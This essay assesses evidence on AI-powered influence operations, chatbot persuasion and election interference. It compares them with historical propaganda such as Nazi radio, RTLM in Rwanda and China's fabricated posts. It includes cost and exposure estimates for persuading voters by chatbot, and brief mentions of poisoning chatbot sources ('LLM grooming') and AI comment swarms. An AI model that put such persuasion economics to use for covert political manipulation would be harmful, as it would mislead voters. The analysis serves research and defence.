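Chatbots may also leave people better informed than the alternatives would. In a July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, six chatbots debunked foreign propaganda about three quarters of the time. Search engines failed to challenge it more often than the chatbots did. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. Google objected that the test questions were rare and unrepresentative. If so, the failures would affect few users.

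People who stop asking chatbots will look for information elsewhere, so it matters how chatbots compare with search. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, Luettgau and colleagues found that conversations with AI increased belief in true political information and reduced belief in false information about as much as searching the internet did. Research by the Brennan Center, which AFP cites, found that leading chatbots kept rejecting common election conspiracy theories even when users repeatedly challenged their answers.

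The correlation between chatbots' answers can also help corrections spread. Once Google had updated its systems, later users who asked about Talarico could get the correction, whereas on X each copy of the video needed its own rebuttal. But chatbots can pass on a correction only after someone has published one. AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to a working paper described by NPR.

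## What AI influence operations have achieved so far

Premise 3 is that AI's influence changes beliefs or conduct outside the laboratory. Most of the published evidence is about the posts, videos and websites that operators produce. It is harder to establish whether the intended audience saw a message and paid attention to it. It is harder still to establish whether the message changed what people believe or do, because researchers do not randomly assign voters to see propaganda.

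DiResta (2026) makes a similar division in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*. She accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but regards their influence on public opinion as an open question. Power is worth separating from persuasion because a campaign can sway many people without changing any decision, and a campaign that misleads only one minister can change an important decision.

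### The Russian campaign of 2016

The best-studied influence operation predates modern language models. During the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the agency had a team of 400 people, who published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak. The often-quoted figure of 126 million Facebook users counts everyone who could have seen the material over two years, and far fewer may have actually seen it.

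*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds. In the last month of the 2016 election campaign, the average feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. But 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and the median user saw none. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, saw about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

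A sample of 1,496 people is too small to detect small effects. Comparing the more exposed half with the less exposed half would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points on a voting question. Surveying the same people repeatedly reduces that margin, but an effect of half a point would probably still go undetected, and Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016 by less than one point each. The heavily exposed group, 1 percent of the sample, is only about 15 people, too few to show what intense exposure does.

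The comparison would also miss any effect that exposed and unexposed users shared. If the Russian posts led journalists to cover a subject, people who never saw the posts would hear about it too. The results also cover only Twitter, not Facebook or the emails that Russian military intelligence stole from Democrats and leaked. The study is good evidence only that the Twitter accounts did not change opinion by a large amount.

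### The elections of 2024

Before the 2024 elections, the World Economic Forum called AI-powered misinformation the world's greatest short-term threat, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*. At the end of that year, Meta concluded that the risks "did not materialize in a significant way". Anthropic reported that election-related activity made up less than 0.5 percent of its models' use, rising to just over 1 percent in the weeks before the US vote. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the network analysis company Graphika, collects these and similar statements.

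These companies have an interest in finding that their products did little harm, and most of their figures don't measure harm. For example, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of US politicians in the month before the election, but many people probably wanted the images as jokes, and anyone with worse intentions could have turned to another tool.

Romania is the most serious case from that year. In December 2024, its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom few had expected to do well, came first. The court's ruling mentioned the opaque use of digital technologies and AI, along with undeclared funding. But the intelligence reports declassified by the president mainly described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers, neither of which requires generative AI. The court did not estimate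 how many votes the campaign had changed. The case therefore provides little evidence about AI's power to persuade, but it shows that an operation can disrupt an election through the state's reaction, regardless of its effect on voters.

### More output, small audiences

The clearest evidence of what AI adds to an operation comes from *Generative propaganda*, a study of a Russia-linked propaganda site before and after it adopted AI tools. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the older ones. Participants were given the articles to read, so the experiment can't show whether publishing more brought the site more readers.

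Sadek and Fulde-Hardy looked at nine operations that used AI and found that most reached hardly anyone outside their own networks. They describe poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters, and AI prompts left by mistake in published articles. One China-based network passed off state television stories as independent news but forgot to remove the broadcaster's logo from some of the pictures. Five of the nine show how far output and audience can diverge:

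| Operation | Output | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| CopyCop (Russia-linked) | More than 200 websites set up in 2025 | Minimal engagement with its posts |
| Shadow Play (pro-China) | More than 4,500 videos on at least 30 YouTube channels | 120 million views, but little real engagement |
| Sneer Review (probably from China) | Posts and comments in English, Chinese and Urdu | No traction apart from artificial amplification |
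| Operation Overload (pro-Russia) | Fake videos of European officials, and a film with an imitation Tom Cruise | Few people outside its own network |
| Operation Undercut (Russia-aligned) | AI cartoons and videos about Moldova's 2025 election | Its own accounts and those that amplify it |

Graphika sells intelligence about such threats, so it has no obvious reason to play them down. But its conclusions rely on public signs of engagement, such as likes and comments, which miss people who read or watch without responding. Shadow Play's videos averaged about 27,000 views. Some of those views may have come from bots, but the rest would still be useful to a propagandist even if nobody commented. The researchers also note that France's agency against foreign digital interference credits CopyCop with very high visibility, which is hard to reconcile with minimal engagement unless people encountered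 its stories elsewhere.

The most ambitious plans come from leaked documents of the Chinese company GoLaxy. The podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025) discusses a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and creates durable fake personas. According to Lawfare, which published the episode, GoLaxy's operations targeted Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election. General Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told reporters that operators could now develop and deliver influence campaigns at a speed and scale "that we've never seen before" (Axios, *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025).

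Documents like these are good evidence of what a company wants to build or sell, but weak evidence of results, because a contractor has an incentive to impress its customers. As of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign like the one GoLaxy describes. The psychological profiles may also be less useful than they sound, because personalisation added little in the laboratory.

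AI companies can see how influence operations use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The influence cases include groups that created hundreds of accounts posing as ordinary people and used them to push one political view for a week. Anthropic found nine such cases, from Russia, Iran, Turkey and elsewhere, according to the Florida radio station WDBO. DiResta adds that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used it to write large numbers of articles.

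Anthropic points out that it may spot an operation while someone is still building it, whereas a social media company has to wait until posts circulate. Early detection helps stop operations but doesn't show what they achieve, because an operation that ends before publication has no audience to measure. OpenAI can also see operations being produced. It banned the accounts behind the fake research institute that Brandt described.

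The European Union's diplomatic service found AI tools in about one in four of the influence operations it detected in 2025, according to Tech Policy Press. In that figure, an operation that used AI once to translate a headline could count the same as one run entirely by AI agents.

In the first half of 2026, accounts in the Iranian campaign that used agents followed about 80,000 people, according to Okaz. The accounts seemed to belong to ordinary residents of large American cities. The figure doesn't measure the campaign's audience, because it doesn't show how many people followed the accounts back or read their posts.

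### The US midterms of 2026

The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first major US vote since AI agents became widely available. Russia, Iran and others tried to sway voters, but US intelligence agencies found that their efforts appeared minimal overall, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. The Russian operation Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts, over 1,000 bots and more than 150,000 posts on X to target American, Israeli and French elections at once. An Iran-linked campaign published about 100 articles under invented names from July 2025, mostly about relations between Iran and the United States. Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. A faked accusation against James Talarico reached a large audience, but he won.

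The Democrats won by a wide margin, as many polls had predicted, so there was no large unexplained swing to suggest a hidden operation. This doesn't rule out an operation that shifted opinion over the previous year, because the polls would have shifted too.

Domestic campaigns used AI far more than foreign ones, and mostly did so openly. CNA reports that spending on AI-generated political adverts rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. Over 90 percent of that spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). One Democratic strategist thought the adverts failed partly because they were absurd. One advert showed left-wing politicians in bronze armour hiding inside a Trojan horse.

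Candidates who lost might have lost by more without the adverts, so their defeats don't prove that the adverts had no effect. A campaign could measure the effect by showing an advert in randomly chosen districts and comparing the results with those in other districts. These adverts are also weak evidence about covert operations, because viewers usually knew who had paid for them and many could see that they were fake.

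Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't measure. He may be right, and the evidence from the midterms doesn't contradict him. But detecting such a loss would take years of surveys, and researchers would then have to separate AI's effect from other causes.

### Changing the subject

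Storm-1516, the group behind the Talarico videos, ran the most successful operation on record without needing to change anyone's mind. It invented stories about luxury goods that Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelenskyy and his wife had supposedly bought, including a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. In the interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University explain how they measured the spread of 11 of these stories on X.

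Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the story appeared, and nobody could discuss it without using the word "Cartier". The researchers could therefore compare the share of posts naming Zelenskyy that also contained "Cartier" before and after the story appeared. In the week after a story's release, posts about it made up on average about 8 percent of all X posts about Zelenskyy.

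The group did this in stages, a process the researchers call narrative laundering. It invented a story, placed it online, and used influencers to introduce it to communities that wanted to believe it. Real people then repeated the story without knowing where it came from. US Vice President JD Vance repeated one such story, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026).

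This is evidence of an effect outside the laboratory, one that a comparison of exposed and unexposed users would miss. Linvill argues that controlling the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, because politicians may mistake what people talk about for what they believe. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that these stories changed a vote on aid to Ukraine. The 8 percent also includes people who mocked or debunked the stories. The researchers chose stories that were already well documented, so they probably chose unusually successful ones.

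The measurement also doesn't isolate AI's contribution. The method works because influencers already have followers, and an operator could have hired them before language models existed. AI can produce a fake witness or a convincing document at low cost, so it may let a group try more stories, which is an advantage if only one in twenty spreads widely.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Simon considers getting people's attention the first bottleneck for AI persuasion, and changing an opinion they already hold a harder one. He expects such bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, including benign uses such as talking people out of conspiracy theories. The operations Graphika describes fit his argument well, since most failed before persuasion could begin.

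In an experiment on immigration reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for a policy on college tuition by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. The researchers also calculated what it would cost to get voters to watch the video or talk to the chatbot in real life.

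For the chatbot, they bought adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each, plus about 5 cents to run the model. If each conversation has a 5 percent chance of producing a lasting change, one change costs $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74. Offering people a dollar to chat lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through a paid survey site lowered it to $48. (The published version of the study gives a range of $48 to $75, according to Simon.)

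The researchers assumed that showing the video would cost $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each. People in an experiment have to watch, but real viewers may not, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain in real life and used the lowest answer, 1 percent. That reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one voter persuaded per 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

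The comparison between the chatbot's $48 to $75 and the video's $100 depends almost entirely on how much of its effect each is assumed to keep. The median expert thought the video would keep 14 percent, which would cut its cost from $100 to about $7. At just over 2 percent, the video would already be cheaper than the chatbot under all three recruitment methods. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would keep 100 percent of its effect. Some difference is reasonable, because a person who chooses to chat is paying attention, but they found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than survey participants did.

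"Persuaded voter" also overstates the result, because the experiment measured support for a tuition policy, and preferences between presidential candidates are harder to shift. However, the chatbot used models that are now old and wrote fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation, about as many as the AI systems in the expert study wrote in one message. A current model might persuade better, and if it doubled the lasting effect, the cost per persuaded voter would halve.

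A cheaper model would barely reduce the $3.68, because running the model accounted for only 5 cents of it. Nearly all the rest paid for people's attention. This is the best support for Simon's argument, and it holds whichever assumption about videos is right.

### An exposure calculation

Suppose an operator targets 10 million people and 1 percent of them start a conversation with its chatbot. Chen and colleagues got a similar rate when they offered a dollar: 8,253 people saw the advert and 73 of them, or 0.9 percent, wrote at least two messages. Suppose also that the conversations change the position of 4 in every 100 people who have them, net of any who move the other way, and that 40 percent of these changes last a month. Then

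10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.04 × 0.40 = 1,600.

The operator has changed the minds of 1,600 people out of 10 million. At $3.68 per conversation, it has spent $368,000, or $230 per lasting change. A government could easily afford that, so money isn't the main obstacle.

The result depends on each number in the same way, since doubling any of them doubles the total. But some have much more room to grow than others:

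| Change to one number | Lasting changes |
|---|---|
| None | 1,600 |
| 100 million people targeted | 16,000 |
| 0.1% start a conversation | 160 |
| 10% start a conversation | 16,000 |
| 2 in 100 change position | 800 |
| 12 in 100 change position | 4,800 |
| 15% of changes last | 600 |
| All changes last, because the conversations take place just before the vote | 4,000 |

A much more persuasive model might triple the total, and perfect timing would multiply it by 2.5. Getting everyone to talk to the model would multiply it by 100. An operator would therefore gain most from finding an audience, and a defender can achieve most by making that harder.

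Whether 1,600 changed votes matter depends on where they are cast. They would be negligible in a national total of tens of millions, but a margin of 537 votes in Florida decided the 2000 US presidential election. To exploit such a narrow margin, an operator would have to know in advance where it would occur, and other campaigns would be spending heavily there too.

The same calculation gives a larger result for an assistant that people already use. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites Pew data showing that about 8 percent of US adults used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In a population of 10 million, that would be 800,000 users, reached without any advertising. With the other numbers unchanged, the result is 12,800 lasting changes. A slant that changed the position of only 1 user in 200 would match the operator's original 1,600 lasting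 changes.

The 8 percent may be too low, since the survey that AFP reported put the share at 40 percent, which would give 64,000. But several assistants share these users. Users also ask for facts much more often than for advice on how to vote, according to research that Bode and Groome describe, and a fact such as the date of the election is hard to slant. Nobody outside the companies controls what the assistants answer, so the larger figures apply mainly to an owner who decides to use an assistant politically, and much less to an outsider who tries to corrupt its sources.

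Neither calculation covers AI swarms, which post fake comments in threads people are already reading, so their targets don't have to start a conversation. A swarm could therefore reach many more people, but its short messages would probably persuade each of them much less. Nobody has measured how many people a real swarm reaches or how much it persuades them.

### Small effects or undetected successes

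Known AI influence operations may have achieved so little because such operations rarely work, or because investigators haven't found the ones that work well.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 100 operations succeed, and that investigators find 80 percent of the failures but only 20 percent of the successes. They would know of 72 failures and 2 successes, and would conclude that fewer than 3 percent of operations succeed, when the real share is 10 percent.

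Detection is incomplete. Twitter expanded its list of Russian accounts from 2016 after it had published an estimate of how many views they had received. Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor their own systems, but not the open models used in the 2026 agent campaigns. Investigators can't easily see into private messaging apps. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that people targeted by such campaigns also have a reason to keep quiet.

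However, an operation's audience is harder to hide than its author. An operation would have to reach very many people to shift a national vote, and popular political posts attract journalists, opponents and fact-checkers. Researchers have followed Storm-1516, the best example of wide reach, for years. Companies also say they publish their most notable cases, and even these mostly have small audiences. Operations aimed at a mass public are therefore more likely to have had small effects than large effects that went unnoticed. The evidence is much weaker for operations aimed at a few hundred members of a local forum, or at a minister's advisers, because these could succeed without attracting attention.

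Researchers could use leaks as one way to tell the two explanations apart, because leaks expose operations that nobody had detected. If several leaks showed that hidden campaigns reached no more people than known ones, the case that successful campaigns go undetected would be much weaker. Researchers would have to check each campaign's reach themselves, because operators are likely to exaggerate it in reports to their funders.

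Investigators could also estimate how many operations they miss by comparing independent lists, much as biologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If a social media platform finds 40 operations, an AI company finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. Together they have found 58, so about 42 remain undetected. This estimate would be too low if some operations are good at avoiding both companies, as the most capable operators would try to do.

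Platforms could avoid part of that problem by investigating who was behind a random sample of the most-viewed political posts, rather than looking for suspicious accounts. If hardly any of the posts came from covert operations, that would suggest there are few large undetected operations on that platform.

A platform that finds an influence operation could measure its effects by removing the posts for a random half of users first, removing them for the rest a few days later, and then surveying both groups. Leaving some people exposed to known propaganda raises an ethical problem. But platforms already take days or weeks to remove many operations, so they could remove the posts sooner for one half and no later than they do now for the other. With a million people in each group, the platform could clearly detect a difference in turnout of even a fifth of a percentage point, if it could match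 its users to public records of who voted.

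## What "unprecedented" means, and the historical comparison

Premise 4 is that AI's influence differs enough from earlier propaganda to be called "unprecedented". People may use the word to refer to scale, mechanism or speed, and evidence that AI's influence is unprecedented in one of these respects gives little support to the claim that it is unprecedented in the others.

If "unprecedented" refers to scale, AI manipulation must exceed the largest earlier case in output, audience or effect. If it refers to mechanism, AI must influence people in a way that no earlier propagandist could, and there must be evidence that this way works, because an ineffective method poses little threat. If it refers to speed, manipulation must develop faster than courts, newsrooms, platforms and election authorities can adapt. Testing this requires measuring how fast the methods spread and how long these institutions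 take to respond.

Schroeder and colleagues write of "unprecedented scale and precision", but they also place AI swarms in a history that runs from the printing press through broadcasting to social media. These claims are compatible because a development can continue a trend and still exceed everything earlier in it.

### What earlier media did

Nobody can rerun an election without radio. But researchers can compare places that a broadcast reached with similar places that it happened to miss.

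*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses two sudden changes in what German stations broadcast to study radio's effect on the Nazi vote. Until 1929 the programmes were mostly apolitical. The democratic Weimar government then added political news in its own favour and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the same stations broadcast Nazi propaganda. The paper estimates the signal strength in each locality from the position and power of the transmitters, and compares how the Nazi vote changed in places with and without reception.

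Radio seems to have held the Nazis back at first. They won 18.2 percent of the vote in September 1930, and researchers estimate they would have won 22.3 percent without radio. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi control, they won 43.9 percent, compared with an estimated 41.0 percent without radio. That 2.9-point difference is about a quarter of the party's gain since the previous November. The Nazis were also attacking Social Democratic meetings and arresting Communist leaders, so radio was one cause among several.

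Once the dictatorship was in place, antisemitic broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews in areas with a history of antisemitism, identified partly from records of pogroms in 1348–1350. In areas without that history, the broadcasts reduced denunciations. Propaganda can therefore backfire when its audience already disagrees with it.

The worst measured case is from Rwanda, where extremists from the Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority in 1994. The radio station RTLM called for the Tutsis' extermination and made clear that the government would not punish the killers. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared villages with better and worse reception, which varied almost randomly because of Rwanda's hills. It measured participation by the number of people prosecuted for violence in each village, and attributed about 51,000 of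 the roughly 509,000 people prosecuted, or 10 percent, to the station. A second station that did not incite genocide had no such effect.

Most of the station's effect on the militias was indirect. It added about 6,000 militia participants in villages that could receive it and about 16,000 through the influence of those villages on their neighbours. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face. These estimates are based on where people could receive the station, not on who listened, so they could be too high or too low if reception is a poor guide to listening.

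An ordinary commercial television channel can also shift votes. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan studied 9,256 American towns, some of which received the conservative channel between 1996 and 2000 because of the timing of its deals with local cable companies. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points more in those towns, or about 200,000 votes nationwide, which they think probably decided the 2000 election. They estimate that Fox News persuaded between 3 and 28 percent of its non-Republican viewers. The range is wide mainly because the estimate depends on whether viewers include everyone who remembered watching in the past week or only the much smaller group who recorded at least half an hour in a diary. An earlier draft of the study found no effect, which is a reason for some caution, but the towns that got the channel had not been moving towards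 the Republicans before it existed.

China is the historical case that AI would have to exceed in volume. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) analysed leaked emails from one district's propaganda office and found 43,757 posts that pretended to be the views of ordinary citizens. More than 200 government agencies contributed nearly all of them. The posts hardly ever argued with anyone. About 80 percent were cheerleading, such as praise for revolutionary martyrs, and many appeared in bursts around unrest or politically sensitive dates.

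King and colleagues estimate that the government produced about 448 million such posts in 2013, or 1.2 million a day. They scaled this up by a factor of nearly 15,000 from 30,215 posts that the district's workers had made in one year, so the true total could be very different. About 212 million of the posts appeared on commercial sites, or about 1 in 380 of the roughly 80 billion posts made there each year. The paper gives 1 in 178, which is the ratio for all 448 million. The researchers could not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

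The Soviet campaign to spread a rumour about AIDS was slow and covert. According to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023), an early article linked the disease to American military research at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to stir up anti-American feeling in India. It got little reaction, and the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, did not launch a major campaign until two years later, in 1985. The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* describes how the KGB and East Germany's secret police used forged documents and supposed experts to spread the story. The earliest conclusive evidence of the campaign is a KGB message from September 1985, so the origin of the earlier article is less certain. The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* calls the campaign a great success at the time, but its reputation is based on how widely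 the story spread. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many people it convinced or what they did as a result.

### Is AI manipulation larger?

The known AI operations produce far fewer posts than China's. Even if King and colleagues overestimated China's output by a factor of ten, it would still be about 45 million posts a year, around 300 times the number that the Russian operation Doppelgänger published on X for its 2026 campaign. China's government has the advantage of posting at home, on platforms that must obey it. Still, a state could already produce fake posts in enormous numbers without AI, as King and colleagues found strong evidence that people had written each of the Chinese posts.

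More than a billion people use popular chatbots, so their audience may well be larger than that of any of these precedents. But the chatbots' owners control access to that audience, and no known influence operation has reached one close to that size.

The effects of AI operations can't be compared with the figures for Germany, Rwanda or the United States, because nobody has measured an AI operation's effect on votes or violence. This is partly because the historical studies relied on hills and cable contracts that kept broadcasts out of some places, which researchers could then compare with the places that received them, whereas a post on X can reach everyone at once. If a company introduces a chatbot in some regions months before others, researchers could use the same approach to see whether attitudes or votes there change.

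For now, then, the evidence doesn't support "unprecedented" in the sense of scale, except perhaps for the potential audience of a few companies.

### Features said to be new

| Feature | Closest precedent | What is left over |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way conversation at mass scale | Broadcasts in Rwanda, followed by face-to-face recruitment | One set of instructions behind every conversation |
| No human crew who might refuse or leak | Simple bots that repeat a message | Tasks that need judgement no longer need a crew |
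| Constant adaptation | A Chinese propaganda office that responded to riots within hours | Frequent testing with hardly any staff |
| False crowds that vary their wording | Hundreds of millions of posts by Chinese officials | A much lower price |
| Access for small actors | Commenters for hire | Less money and skill needed |

Two-way conversation is the capability most likely to be new. RTLM needed local leaders to carry its message into conversations, and they could have refused or changed it. An AI operator can direct a million conversations with one instruction. These conversations are also private, so a rival campaign can't answer arguments it never sees, whereas opponents of the Nazis could at least hear the regime's radio broadcasts. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) similarly argues that when different groups receive different messages, a correction may miss the people who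 need it. However, a chatbot lacks the standing that Rwanda's recruiters had in their communities.

The lack of a human crew who could refuse orders matters less than it first appears. Simple bots had no such crew either, although they could do little more than repeat a message. Human crews have also not been a dependable safeguard: hundreds of thousands of people took part in the killing in Rwanda, and agencies throughout the Chinese district contributed posts as part of their normal work.

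Leaks are a better safeguard. Researchers know the details of the Chinese programme only because a blogger published the district's emails. But King and colleagues don't know how the blogger got them, and a hacker could steal the files of an AI operation just as easily. An operator who uses a commercial model also runs a new risk, because the company behind the model may report the operation.

Propagandists have long wanted to adapt their messages constantly. After riots in Xinjiang in 2013, the Chinese propaganda office sent an email about them at 5:30 p.m., and by 8 p.m. it had reported creating hundreds of posts, apparently to change the subject. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI systems to run thousands of experiments an hour to improve their messages. No human office could do that, but audience size still limits how much each experiment can reveal.

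China already had fake crowds on a vast scale whose posts varied in wording, and they were hard to detect. King and colleagues cite an earlier team that searched the Chinese platform Weibo with statistical methods and found no evidence of large-scale government posting. Ordinary users did no better, and the people they accused of posting for the government included a comedian, a lawyer and a former chief economist of the World Bank. Such crowds were therefore possible without AI, but AI makes them affordable to many more people.

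Small groups could already buy some of this. In China, anyone willing to pay can hire the "Internet water army", whose members post fake comments. A group with an open model doesn't need the money for a large team or the skill to write in a foreign language. It still needs an audience, which Fox News and RTLM had because they controlled a channel.

LLM grooming isn't among these five features, but it may be the best example of a new mechanism because it targets software first. Website owners have tried to fool search engines for decades. However, a search engine shows people a link to the site, while a chatbot can restate the site's claim in an answer that looks independent. The mechanism is therefore partly new, though nobody has measured its effect on users.

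### When a change of degree becomes a change of kind

Scala writes that AI did not invent propaganda but changes its economics. Ferrara also accepts that fraud and propaganda are much older than AI and says that what has changed is their economics and practicality, yet he concludes that this is more than the old misinformation on a larger scale. They disagree less about the facts than about whether a large enough fall in cost makes fraud and propaganda different in kind.

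A fall in the cost of sending messages can sometimes make an unprofitable campaign profitable. An advertiser makes money if the share of recipients who buy is greater than the cost of a message divided by the profit from a sale. If a letter costs 50 cents and a sale earns $50, 1 recipient in 100 has to buy. If an email costs a thousandth of a cent, 1 in 5 million is enough. Cheap email made mass spam profitable, which no amount of effort could have done with paper letters.

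This type of argument needs a threshold at which something that used to be impossible or pointless becomes worthwhile. For AI persuasion, the obvious candidate is the point at which human labour stops limiting the number of conversations. If A people are willing to talk and the operator's staff have time for L conversations, the operator gets the smaller of the two numbers, so removing the labour limit helps only if L was below A.

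In the exposure calculation in the previous section, an operator targeted 10 million people and 1 percent of them started a conversation, so A was 100,000. At nine minutes each, the average in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, those conversations would take 15,000 hours. The table shows how many people would be needed to conduct them, assuming each works 1,900 hours a year, 40 hours a week, and handles one conversation at a time.

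| Conversations | Full-time staff for one year | Full-time staff for one week |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (1 percent of the target population) | 8 | 375 |
| 10 million (the whole target population) | 790 | 37,500 |
| 1 billion (roughly one for each chatbot user) | 79,000 | 3.75 million |

Eight people could therefore have done the job in a year. The Russian agency behind the 2016 campaign, with its 400 staff, could have done it in the week before the vote. For a state, the main limit was probably the number of people willing to talk, which AI does little to raise.

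The savings are also modest. Chen and colleagues paid $3.63 in advertising for each conversation and about 5 cents to run the model. If a worker earning $20 an hour had held a nine-minute conversation instead, labour would have cost $3 and the total would have risen from $3.68 to $6.63. AI cuts the cost by 44 percent in this example, which is useful to a campaign but far less than the saving from replacing letters with email. The comparison doesn't account for the fact that AI may persuade better than the worker, which would widen the gap.

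The threshold is more convincing for fake comments in threads that people are already reading, because the operator doesn't have to pay to reach them. A comment that takes a worker one minute costs 33 cents at the same wage, and an AI-written one should cost well under 5 cents. The lower cost helps a group of five people with a laptop a great deal, but does little for a state that can order its officials to write comments. Nobody knows how much influence the comments would give the small group.

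AI's ability to replace human labour matters most for popular assistants. No company could employ millions of people to answer everyone's questions, so private conversation with a whole population was impossible before AI. The argument that a large enough change in degree becomes a change in kind is therefore strongest for the owners of these assistants, and weakest for the covert foreign campaigns that people usually have in mind when they call the threat unprecedented.

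### Are institutions falling behind?

False stories spread faster than they used to. The Soviet rumour barely spread for two years, while the fake videos about James Talarico reached a large audience within a day. But social media explains much of that difference, and fact-checkers had responded to the videos by the next day.

Ferrara gives a reason to expect slower adaptation elsewhere. Many institutions rely on evidence that used to be hard to fake, such as a familiar voice, convincing paperwork or a consistent personal history across several websites. When AI makes this evidence easy to fake, a bank or a court has to change how it verifies evidence as well as remove individual fakes.

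Some of these changes are easy. A company can require its staff to call back on a known number before they transfer money. Others are harder, and *How AI Threatens Democracy* (Kreps and Kriner, 2023) gives the example of letters to elected officials. Legislators use these letters to find out which voters care strongly about an issue, and machine-written mail could mislead them. Opinion polls are mostly safe from this, according to Kreps and Kriner, but a poll may not show who cares enough to write. Even authoritarian governments need genuine signals of this kind. King and colleagues think China's leaders tolerate much online criticism because it helps them judge local officials.

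Propaganda has also spread faster than institutions could respond before. The Nazis gained votes from radio after controlling it for five weeks, and by the summer of 1933 they had outlawed every other party. In Rwanda, the radio station RTLM began broadcasting in July 1993 and the genocide had ended a year later, but the international tribunal did not rule against the station's founders until 2003. Anyone who calls AI manipulation unprecedented because of its speed therefore has to show that the delay is getting longer or that more harm happens during it.

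Researchers could test this by recording when techniques such as copied bot posts, cloned voices and accounts run by AI agents first caused harm, and when an effective countermeasure to each became routine. A gap that grew with each new technique would support the claim. The cases described here are too few and too different to show a trend.

### The argument from past panics

Sceptics also point out that people have worried about nearly every new medium. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben cites an American paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Similar worries followed about television, video games and social media. Orben argues that researchers start almost from scratch each time, and that the public has often moved on to the next technology before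 the researchers have an answer. Her argument is about how societies respond to new media, and it doesn't show that the media were harmless.

In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier applied this kind of scepticism to AI and forecast that generative AI would not make misinformation much worse. They argued that people already ignore most of the false content available to them, so more or better content would have little effect, and they doubted that personalisation would change this. The forecast has held up fairly well. Most known operations have had small audiences, and personalisation added very little in experiments. But they wrote before AI systems had beaten expert human persuaders in long conversations and AI agents had run fake accounts, so the forecast's success so far is weaker evidence about those uses.

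Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a chance from a short record. If s of n past alarms about new media were justified, it puts the chance that the next one is justified at (s + 1)/(n + 2). If there had been five alarms, all false, the chance would be 1/7, or 14 percent. If two of seven had been justified, it would be 3/9, or 33 percent. Neither figure is low enough to dismiss a serious danger, and both depend on which alarms are counted.

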